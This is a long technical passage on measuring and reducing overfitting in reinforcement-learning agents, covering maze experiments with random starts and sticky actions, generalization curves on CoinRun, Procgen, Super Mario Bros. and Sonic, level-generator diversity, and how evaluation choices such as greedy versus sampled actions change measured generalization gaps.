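Holding out levels requires a generator, or at least a supply of levels. Atari researchers had neither, so they relied on random starts and sticky (randomly repeated) actions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these methods work on agents that use neural networks. In their mazes, a random start puts the agent on a random square but leaves the walls, objects and rewards unchanged.

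They first applied the randomness during training, to see whether it prevented overfitting. Random starts slightly improved the held-out scores in BASIC mazes, but the agents still fitted mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25 had much the same effect, alone or together with random starts. In BLOCKS mazes, the combination made large numbers of random mazes harder to fit. In TUNNEL mazes, it left the training scores about the same and raised the held-out scores, though a serious gap remained between the two.

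The experiments also tested whether randomness could reveal overfitting, by adding it to the training levels only after the agents were trained. Agents that did badly in new mazes kept their high scores. Varying the probability of repeating an action from 0 to 1 didn't reveal overfitting either, because agents trained on 10 levels and agents trained on 10,000 had almost the same scores at every value.

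To see why, Zhang and colleagues traced individual episodes in mazes they considered representative. One of their agents had trained on ten TUNNEL mazes and did poorly in new ones. In one new maze, it took a nearby diamond and then stayed in its corner until time ran out. In a training maze, it collected everything in about 30 steps. With sticky actions, it needed about 45 steps in the same maze and still earned nearly the maximum reward. When the environment moved it up instead of right, it stepped back down and tried again.

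A repeated action usually puts the agent one square away from its intended position. Because its policy is probabilistic, the agent had very likely strayed onto those squares many times in training and learned what to do there. The right move is also often the same on neighbouring squares, so an action chosen one step earlier is often still reasonable. Zhang and colleagues describe what such an agent has stored as a "soft" lookup table, which tolerates small deviations that the Brute could not.

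Even extreme stickiness had little effect. In most of the tests, the environment repeated the action the agent last *chose*, so with a repeat probability of 0.99 it carried out nearly every choice one step late. The agent trained on ten mazes still collected everything in the maze that Zhang and colleagues traced. If the environment instead repeats the action it last *carried out*, a probability of 0.99 keeps any agent standing still at the start, so agents fail whether or not they generalize.

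Random starts move the agent much further, and they did expose overfitting in the agent trained on ten mazes. When it began a familiar maze from an unfamiliar square, it stayed in one corner for all 200 steps and walked into walls more than 130 times. An agent trained on 10,000 mazes went directly from the same square to a diamond and the key. It left the other diamond behind, although moving costs nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer random starts to sticky actions for mazes. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls what random starts test "out-of-trajectory" generalization, meaning generalization to paths the agent doesn't usually take through an environment it has trained in.

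But random starts did not reveal overfitting in a third agent, which had trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. Because the rewards were random, it could only memorize which objects were good in each maze. It had also learned a general navigation skill, so it could reach those objects from any starting point in a training maze. Random starts test navigation but don't change which objects are good, so what the agent had memorized still applied.

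Sticky actions can also lower the score of the agent that should generalize better. In one trace, they pushed the agent trained on 10,000 mazes into a harmful object, and it finished with about 1.1. The agent trained on ten mazes earned about 2.1 in the same maze under the same conditions. These are single episodes, and such accidents should even out over many, but they add noise to a test that already fails to separate the agents.

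Watching an agent play isn't a reliable way to detect overfitting either. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes agents trained to imitate an expert at Atari games, with a few added pixels on the screen that showed the expert's move. A control group saw random values in those pixels and had to rely on the game itself. Both groups played at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but could with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence the agent's choice.

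Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping training and test levels apart even when the environment is already noisy.

### What the network prefers

The agents trained with random rewards memorized 1,000 mazes, but agents with the same kinds of network generalized almost perfectly from 1,000 ordinary ones. An agent that can memorize its training mazes therefore won't necessarily memorize them. Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some solutions more easily than others.

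They compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole grid, so whatever it learns about a diamond in one corner applies to diamonds everywhere. In a fully connected network, every input has its own connections, so it has to learn about each square separately. The ordinary mazes suit the convolutional network because an object is worth the same wherever it is. The held-out returns in BASIC mazes without flipped rewards were as follows.

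| Training levels | Fully connected | Convolutional | Larger convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

All of these agents scored 2.1 on their training levels. The fully connected networks memorized 10,000 random mazes slightly better than the ordinary convolutional ones, with a training return of 1.3 against 1.2. The larger convolutional networks memorized them better still, with a training return of 1.6, yet did better than the fully connected networks in new ordinary mazes. So the fully connected networks did not generalize worse simply because they had more room to memorize.

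Other work also suggests that agents do better when the network's architecture suits the task. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) compared two networks that learned to predict how a grid world responds to an agent's actions, a convolutional network with 1,201 parameters and a fully connected one with 10,650. Agents that relied on the convolutional network reliably did better. Zhang and colleagues had left open how to define such a match between network and task mathematically. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) did so for one artificial classification task in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* They proved that, under most gradient-based training methods, a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of inputs, while a convolutional network needs a fixed number. They designed the task to make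 the difference provable, so their result gives no reason to expect as large a difference in a maze.

The number of training levels an agent needs depends partly on its network, so a gap between training and held-out performance measured with one kind of network may not hold for another.

### Limits of the maze experiments

All these results come from one family of small mazes and one learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues didn't test DQN or any other method that learns action values without a separate policy. Their agents also received unusually clean input, with a grid for each object and no distracting scenery. Agents that learn from screen pixels can overfit to more irrelevant details, so they may need more training levels than the agents in these mazes did.

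The held-out mazes also came from the same generator as the training mazes, so they can't show how an agent copes with a different kind of maze. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) trained simulated robots to navigate maps from several generators and found that the variety of generators mattered more for generalization than any other training factor. Robots trained on all the generators beat the specialists on two kinds of map, including mazes, and came within 0.4 percentage points of them on two others.

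The basic design is still in use. *SERA* (2026) trained a small network to write out a route through a maze of 17 by 17 squares, with 7,424 mazes for training and 400 held out. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used random 8 by 8 mazes and held out one goal colour and two goal shapes, which appeared only in the tests.

Zhang and colleagues don't think memorization is always a fault. People "overfit" when they build muscle memory, which lets them act quickly without thinking through each movement. In the paper's example, an experienced cyclist can't ride a bicycle altered so that turning the handlebars left steers the wheel right, and may need months to relearn. The researchers consider such habits safe because people notice when one has failed and go back to thinking. The agent trained on ten mazes had no such fallback and kept walking into the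 wall until its time ran out.

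## How many training levels an agent needs

In the small BASIC mazes, 1,000 training levels were enough for agents to play new mazes almost as well as familiar ones. Agents in other games have needed from 4,000 to more than 60,000 levels. Some failed on unfamiliar levels even after training on an unlimited number, because all the training levels came from the same narrow distribution. Researchers find how many levels a given agent needs in a given game by drawing a generalization curve.

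### Drawing a generalization curve

A generalization curve plots the scores on training levels and held-out levels against the number of training levels. The experimenter trains a separate agent from scratch for each number of levels. These numbers grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, because 500 extra levels make a large difference to an agent trained on 100 levels but very little to one trained on 50,000. All agents use the same network, settings and number of training steps. After training, each agent plays its own training levels and some held-out levels without further learning.

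Nesting the training sets, so that the 1,000 levels include the first 100, helps because the extra levels are then the only difference between two agents' training. For example, one agent can train on seeds 0 to 99 and another on seeds 0 to 999. But if the first 100 levels are unusually easy, they distort the results at every set size, so the experimenter should repeat the experiment a few times with new sets.

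Another agent trains on a new level in every episode. Because the levels don't repeat, it can't memorize them, so its score shows what the network can learn in the given number of steps. The other agents' held-out scores should approach that score as their training sets grow.

The number of training steps also affects the result. If that number is fixed, an agent trained on more levels plays each one less often, so a low score on a large set of levels may only mean that the agent needed more training.

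### CoinRun

The best-known curve of performance against number of training levels comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who trained eight PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and a ninth on unlimited levels. The ninth agent played about two million different levels in 256 million steps. The researchers averaged each score over 10,000 episodes and ran the whole experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

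They did this for two networks. Nature-CNN is the three-layer convolutional network that DQN used in 2015. IMPALA-CNN is a deeper convolutional network with residual blocks. The only reward in CoinRun is for reaching the coin, so the scores are percentages of levels solved. (The gaps come from the unrounded scores.)

| Training levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels | Gap | Nature, training | Nature, new levels | Gap |
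|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 |

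An IMPALA agent trained on 500 levels fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of those levels and on about 1 in 5 new ones. The gap between the two failure rates mostly closes by 4,000 training levels.

The bottom row shows how noisy the measurements are. An agent that never sees a level twice has nothing to overfit to, yet the measured gaps there are 0.8 and −0.2, so differences of less than a point mean little. Cobbe and colleagues describe overfitting as still noticeable at 16,000 levels for Nature-CNN. The gap of 1.7 is weak evidence for that. Stronger evidence is that the agent's success rate on new levels is 2.5 points lower than that of the agent trained on unlimited levels.

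With 100 training levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN did equally badly on new levels. With 500 or more, IMPALA-CNN did much better, and with 2,000 it did about as well as Nature-CNN with unlimited levels. With 500 training levels, an even larger version of IMPALA-CNN did better still, as did agents trained with regularization, but the researchers saw diminishing returns from making the network any bigger.

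### Why the training score falls and then rises

Nature-CNN's training score falls from 99.5% to 88.9% as the set of training levels grows, then recovers slightly. The same thing happens on a larger scale in CoinRun-Platforms, the harder version with many coins, where each coin is worth 1 and collecting all of them earns 9 more. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on it for two billion steps, using an IMPALA network with an LSTM (a memory component), and averaged three runs.

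| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

The fall happens because an agent can memorize 100 levels, but with 1,600 levels it has sixteen times as many to memorize and, for the same total training, a sixteenth of the practice on each.

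The rise in training score is more surprising, because in supervised learning the training score usually keeps falling as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels happen to be much easier than others, and an agent can learn a skill on an easy level, such as jumping over a monster when little else is in the way, and then use it on a hard one. These skills are more useful when the training set is larger, because they work on more of the training levels.

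The table also shows that closing the gap takes fewer training levels than reaching the highest return on new levels. The gap is almost gone at 6,400 training levels, but the return on new levels keeps rising from 11.4 to 15.9 as more are added. An experimenter who stopped adding levels once the gap had closed would have missed more than a quarter of the achievable score.

Agents needed many more training levels for mazes. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of squares around it and has to find the goal in a maze up to 25 squares wide. These agents had an LSTM and trained for 256 million steps.

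| Training levels | Training mazes solved (%) | New mazes solved (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.2 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 | −0.5 |

With 16,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance is still nearly 12 points on the mazes, though it had vanished on CoinRun for the same kind of convolutional network. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the agent's memory component is the cause. An agent that can't see the whole maze has to remember where it has been, and they questioned whether an LSTM learns to do that in a way that carries over to new mazes, but they didn't settle the question.

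### Sixteen games: the Procgen benchmark

CoinRun and its two relatives were a small sample of games, all by the same designers. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) expanded the sample to 16 games, called Procgen, which they also designed themselves. Besides CoinRun, Procgen includes a maze, a space shooter, a game like *Frogger* and one in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. Each game's generator controls the layout, the graphics and where and when enemies appear.

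Procgen has two standard protocols. On the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 24 hours on one GPU. On the easy setting, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which took about three hours. Both protocols test the agent on the full range of levels, which includes the training levels, but the agent has almost no chance of drawing one.

To average across games with different scoring, the researchers rescale each return $R$:

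$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and it is high for some games. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10, this blind agent earns 5, so it solves about half the levels just by moving and jumping. An agent that solves 67% of them would have a normalized score of only 0.34. This makes the results of the CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels look worse, although they played an earlier, slightly different version of the game.

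The researchers plotted generalization curves by training PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the suite, gives a much lower figure, stating that all 16 games require 500 to 1,000 levels before agents can generalize. The figures differ because they refer to different parts of the curve. Agents begin to do well on new levels somewhere between 500 and 1,000 training levels, and by 10,000 they have closed the gap even in the games that need the most levels.

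Cobbe and colleagues set the hard protocol at 500 training levels, near the point where generalization begins, so that the benchmark would produce a large gap between training and test scores. This gap is useful for comparing algorithms that must learn from few levels, but it doesn't mean an agent trained on more levels couldn't learn the game. In some games, the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels.

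Here too, wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels. The researchers multiplied the number of channels (feature maps) in each layer of IMPALA-CNN by two and by four, which gives roughly four and sixteen times as many parameters. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn.

The researchers also tested the setup most like Atari, in which agents played a fixed sequence of levels, moving on when they finished a level and starting again when they failed. The agents became competent on the first several levels in most games and rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

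In the last experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on eight of the games, using one hand-picked difficult level for each. A random player would almost never find a reward on these levels, and after 200 million steps the agents' average return was still 0. The same algorithm makes good progress when it trains on many levels of the same games. This fits the idea of an implicit curriculum, in which easier levels teach the skills for harder ones, though the researchers didn't check the order in which the agents learned them.

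The hard protocol, like the easy one, is still in use, with variations. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500 hard levels but only eight of the games and 50 million steps, a quarter of the original number. Its scores can be compared with each other but not with scores after 200 million steps. Keshari found that the measured gap also depends on how the agent picks its actions during the test.

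### A curve for *Super Mario Bros.*

In *Stack more levels* (November 2026), Arimura, Li and Togelius drew a curve of this kind for a much older game, *Super Mario Bros.* They trained PPO agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents earned reward for advancing through the level and for finishing it. "Runners" earned no other reward, "killers" got a bonus for each enemy they defeated, and "collectors" got one for collecting coins and power-ups. The table shows the percentage of new levels won.

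| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

The results in the first three rows resemble those from CoinRun. After that, the runner levels off, the collector keeps improving and the killer gets worse, although the agents share a game, a network and a set of levels. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of training steps hurts the killer. With 50,000 levels it visits each one a fifth as often as with 10,000, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running past them. The researchers didn't test this by training any agent for longer.

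The scoring was generous because a level counted as won if the agent finished it in any of ten attempts. An agent with a one-in-ten chance on every level would score about 65%. The researchers reported no scores on the training levels, so it is impossible to say how much of the runner's failure is overfitting. The runner may never have learned to play well. They also kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, which may be harder than the average training level.

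### Few levels, made by hand: *Sonic*

All of these experiments rely on a level generator. Before CoinRun, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built the benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast* from the existing levels of three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. They used 47 of the 58 usable levels for training and 11 for testing. Each test level came from a part of a game whose other levels were in the training set, so its scenery and objects were mostly familiar but its layout was new.

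An agent earned 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. Its result on a test level was its average score over the million steps it practiced there. PPO agents that started from scratch averaged 1,489. Training first on the 47 training levels roughly doubled that to 3,128, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, averaged 2,749 without seeing any training levels. Four people, who had two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level, averaged 7,438.

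Joint training ran for hundreds of millions of steps, but the agents' scores on the test levels, measured before any practice on them, hardly rose after the first few million. After about 50 million steps, getting better at the training levels no longer helped the agents on the test levels, even when they practiced on the test levels first.

With 11 test levels, a single level can shift the average. On Green Hill Zone Act 2, prior training raised the score from 2,478 to 8,769, and this level accounts for over a third of the average improvement. On Star Light Zone Act 3, prior training lowered the score from 2,134 to 1,445, although the agents had learned to play the zone's other two acts fairly well.

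Nichol and colleagues had 47 *Sonic* levels and couldn't make more, which is too few to plot a proper curve of performance against the number of training levels. They also acknowledged that mastering a level partly involves memorizing it. One of their baselines ignored the screen and replayed its best sequences of moves, much as the Brute did on Atari. It averaged a score of 1,904, higher than PPO trained from scratch.

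### Where the levels come from

A generator can produce enough training levels, but agents can overfit to the generator as well. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues tested this on four simple arcade games in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018). Each game had five human-made levels and a generator that the researchers wrote. The table shows average scores on the human-made levels of their version of *Zelda*, where the player has to find a key and leave through a door without being killed. All the agents trained for 60 million steps. Scores on levels that an agent trained on are in bold.

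| Training levels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Level 0 only | **6.97** | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Level 4 only | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | **5.93** |
| Levels 0 to 3 | **6.95** | **7.17** | **7.20** | **8.17** | 1.91 |
| Generated, all hard | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 |
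| Generated, easy to hard | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 |
| Highest possible score | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Agents trained on one level scored below random play in five of their eight tests on the other human-made levels. They kept making moves that suited their training level, whereas a random player tries different moves.

Agents that got a new generated level in every episode did better than that, but not well. On Level 4, the agents trained on four human-made levels beat both groups trained on an unlimited supply of generated levels. The comparison covers only one test level and four agents per group, so not much can be concluded from it. It does show that training on a few levels of the right kind can work better than training on any number of others.

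How well skills carried over to human-made levels depended on the game. They carried over well in *Solarfox*, where the player collects gems and dodges bullets. The agent trained on hard generated levels reached 63% of the highest possible score on new generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-made ones, though the researchers had finished only one run. In *Frogs*, the best agents won 57% of new hard generated levels but no episodes on any human-made level. Justesen and colleagues compared the two kinds of level statistically and found that one human-made *Frogs* level has a river in the starting row, which their generator never produces. That explains one of the five failures, but they couldn't explain the other four.

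The results on *Frogs* also support using a curriculum. Agents that trained only on hard generated levels learned nothing. The agents that reached a 57% win rate started on easy levels, and the difficulty rose a little after every win and fell after every loss.

*Beyond Specialization* reports the same problem in simulated robots that had to drive to a goal without hitting anything. The robots trained for 100 million steps on maps from one of four generators or from all four, and the maps were replaced every million steps. The sparse generator scatters obstacles in open space, the maze generator builds corridors, the graph generator makes irregular passages, and the tile generator assembles warehouses, caves and labyrinths from small pieces. Each figure is the success rate on 1,000 test maps, averaged over three training runs.

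| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tile | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The sparse specialist scored 99.5% on held-out sparse maps, but in the mazes it drove straight at the goal and crashed in 96.7% of runs. A test on sparse maps alone would have missed this failure. The maze specialist transferred much better, scoring 84.6% on sparse maps. Of the four specialists, the one trained on the most varied generator had the best average.

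Even the robots trained on all four generators failed in about a quarter of the mazes, mostly by running out of time. More training maps would probably not have prevented these failures, because the robots lacked route information that no set of training levels could supply. *Beyond Specialization* reports that giving such robots directions from a route planner raised their success rate in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8% with the same training maps.

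The choice of levels can matter more than their number, even among a handful. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) trained warehouse robots with PPO to avoid blocking one another. Training on one layout gave a success rate of 34.3%, and adding a second raised it to 57.9% with the same number of training steps. Robots trained on the first layout and three others full of conflicts had a success rate of only 9.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be luck.

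*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) varied the scenes and the objects separately in training robots that had already learned to handle objects. Training on more scenes with the same object raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. But the robots initially did worse with new objects than before this training, and only one of the two methods made up the loss as scenes were added. With that method, training on eight different objects, with one scene each, improved results on new objects.

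### Seeds and environments for language models

Researchers who train language models with rewards face the same choice between more problems from one source and more sources. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on collections of environments that generate problems whose answers a program can check. All four models did better on 50 environments kept out of training when they had trained on larger collections. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain why the models trained on fewer environments did worse.

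The most careful measurements so far are by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task one at a time, over a 32-fold range with nested sets. When they added environments or tasks, they kept the amount of training the same. They define the loss as $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on held-out tasks, and fit

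$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $D$ is the quantity they increase and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large it gets. The larger the exponent $\alpha$, the more each increase helps. For a model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics and coding problems, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. At those rates, 32 times as many environments divide the removable part of the loss by about 4.1, and 32 times as many attempts divide it by only 1.5.

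He and colleagues count an environment as new only if its tools, rules or checking program differ. When they changed only the seed or the starting state, which is all that separates two CoinRun levels, $\alpha$ was 0.07. This can be reconciled with the CoinRun curve, where new seeds helped a lot. CoinRun agents start out knowing nothing, and their curve is also flat once they have several thousand levels. The language models had already learned from large amounts of text, and the experiments on environments held the number of tasks at 10,240. The order of the three exponents was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task tested, and the researchers stand by the order rather than the exact values.

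## What to report when measuring a gap

How an experimenter measures the two scores behind a generalization gap can change the gap as much as the agent does. Keshari showed this by testing the same trained networks in several ways. For each of eight Procgen games, Keshari trained six agents, three with each of two network designs, using PPO on 200 levels for 8 million steps.

Keshari recommends saving one copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and testing it on both sets of levels, with the agent choosing its actions in the same way on each set. The experimenter fixes the draw of levels with a seed and has a random player play the same levels. Before seeing any results, the experimenter also decides which statistical tests to run and how to correct them for the number of games. Keshari includes most of these steps because leaving them out changed one of Keshari's results.

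### Sampled and greedy actions

During training, a PPO agent samples its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. In a test, it can either sample or act greedily, always taking the most probable action. If the policy gives "left" 40% and three other actions 20% each, the sampling agent goes left 40% of the time and the greedy agent goes left every time. The two behave almost identically once the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action.

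Keshari tested the same checkpoints on the same levels under both rules. These are the returns after 8 million steps, averaged over the six agents for each game. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the rounded scores.

| Game | Random play, new levels | Sampled, training levels | Sampled, new levels | Sampled gap | Greedy, new levels | Greedy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 17.89 | −1.26 |
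| FruitBot | −2.66 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | 25.79 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 4.40 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 3.19 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.57 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 2.28 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

In Miner, where the agent digs for diamonds, the sampled policy scored 5.93 on new levels, about five times as much as random play. The greedy version of the same networks scored 0.60, half as much as random play. Someone who tested only the greedy version would have concluded that the agents had learned nothing useful for new levels. The gap between training and new levels is also smaller for the greedy version, because it did no better than random play even on the training levels (1.21, against 1.24 for random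 play).

Greedy play scored much lower than sampling actions from the policy in Miner, CoinRun and Heist, but higher in FruitBot, so no simple correction converts one kind of score into the other.

A greedy agent can repeat a useless move indefinitely, like the DQN agent in Ghosh's clothing game that kept guessing the same wrong label, whereas a sampling agent eventually tries something else. Keshari also considered that the probability of one move may be split over several buttons. Procgen has 15 actions, but in Miner they have only five distinct effects. If the policy splits a 36% probability of "left" evenly over three buttons and gives 20% to a single button for "up", the greedy agent goes up. Keshari therefore added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before picking the most probable move. This did not significantly improve the score in any of the eight games, and in Miner the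 score was 0.47, so split probabilities are at most a small part of the explanation.

Published Procgen results mostly come from sampling the agent's actions. In the audit of twelve codebases released between 2019 and 2025, eleven tested on held-out levels, and all of them sampled the actions of their PPO-like agents. The twelfth trained on the full range of levels and held none out. Only two of the eleven set the sampling rule explicitly, while three inherited it from a default argument and six reused the training code's sampling call. The audit covers only released code, and some published results may have come from other scripts. Sampling is a sound choice because it measures the policy that the algorithm trained, but a newcomer's greedy test results are not directly comparable with these published results. DQN differs because its trained policy is the greedy one.

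An experimenter can tell in advance when the choice will matter. The entropy of the policy,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

measures how widely it spreads its probability. It is 0 if one action is certain and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ if all 15 are equally likely. StarPilot had the lowest average entropy, 1.79, and there the two rules agreed within the noise. Every game in which greedy play fell to the level of random play had an entropy above 2. High entropy is a reason to report both rules, but it doesn't show that an agent has learned nothing. Miner's entropy was 2.09, and about two thirds of it came from probability spread over equivalent buttons.

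All of these agents were weak, with an average Procgen-normalized score of 0.19 on new levels, where an agent trained without seeing the screen scores 0. They trained for about a third of the standard 25 million steps, and Keshari left out the usual reward rescaling. Better-trained agents usually concentrate their probability on fewer actions, so the action rule probably matters less for them. The experiments also cover only one algorithm and eight of Procgen's 16 games.

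### The random floor

Miner and Heist have almost the same sampled gap, 1.55 and 1.54, but their agents did quite differently relative to random play. Keshari uses the term "random floor" for the return of a player that picks every action uniformly at random. The Miner agents scored 6.24 above the floor on their training levels and 4.76 above it on new ones, so they kept about three quarters of their gain over random play. The Heist agents scored 0.88 above the floor on training levels and 0.27 below it on new ones.

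Longer training made the pattern in Heist clearer. The agent earns 10 for reaching a gem behind locked doors and 0 otherwise, so a return of 3 means that it solves 30% of the levels. After 25 million steps, the sampled policies averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones, where pressing buttons at random averages 3.15. The gap of 3.94 is therefore real and extreme overfitting. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the policies and random play on new levels runs from −0.73 to +0.44, so a small amount of transfer is possible. These runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps were not the only change. But in the original Procgen paper, which used its own protocol, the Heist curve for new levels also ends near 2.

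The experimenter should measure the random-play floor on both sets of levels, which takes minutes, because one set can be easier than the other. In Heist, random play earned 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the new ones, a gap of 0.39 without any learning. That gap is barely larger than its standard error, about 0.34, and may be due to chance, but it would still be wrong to credit or blame an agent for it.

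The blind agent that marks 0 on the normalized scale is a stricter baseline than uniformly random play. In CoinRun it scores 5, against 3.28 for random play on Keshari's new levels, so an agent can beat random play without learning to use what it sees.

### Ranking two agents

Researchers usually measure gaps to compare agents, and they take a smaller gap as a sign of better generalization. For agents A and B,

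$$\mathrm{gap}_A - \mathrm{gap}_B = \left(R_A^{\text{train}} - R_B^{\text{train}}\right) - \left(R_A^{\text{new}} - R_B^{\text{new}}\right).$$

If two agents both play new levels at chance, the difference between their scores on those levels is only noise. The comparison of their gaps then depends on their training scores, and the agent that learned its training levels less well has the smaller gap.

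Keshari's two network designs, IMPALA and FPN, came close to this in Heist. Unlike IMPALA, FPN also combines features from its earlier layers. The comparison uses sampled scores after 25 million steps, with six runs per design.

| Player | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 7.14 | 2.67 | 4.47 |
| FPN | 6.75 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

FPN's gap is smaller by 1.06 (p = 0.0006), but this does not show that FPN generalizes better. FPN's lower training score accounts for 0.39 of the difference. The other 0.67 is the difference between two test scores, one above the floor and one below it, and neither is distinguishable from the floor. A small gap is not enough to show generalization, since the random player has the smallest gap of all.

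The same problem can arise when scores are well above the floor. In StarPilot at 25 million steps, the two designs also had significantly different gaps (p = 0.010), but their scores on new levels did not differ significantly (p = 0.90). IMPALA had the larger gap because it scored higher on its training levels, which is not a fault.

### One checkpoint, the same levels

The comparison in Heist also depended on which levels the test included. Unless the experimenter sets a seed, Procgen draws a new selection of test levels every time, so testing the same network twice gives two different scores. Keshari made three seeded draws of 128 episodes each. The p-value for the difference between the two designs on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the draw, so a researcher could report a difference or no difference from the same networks. Averaging each agent's score over several seeded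 draws, with the same draws for every agent and for the random player, addresses this problem. Repeated tests of one network do not count as extra runs.

The checkpoint also has to be fixed. Six of the audited codebases report running averages from training. They treat training and test levels alike, so the two scores are comparable, but the gap between them does not describe any single agent that someone could save and use.

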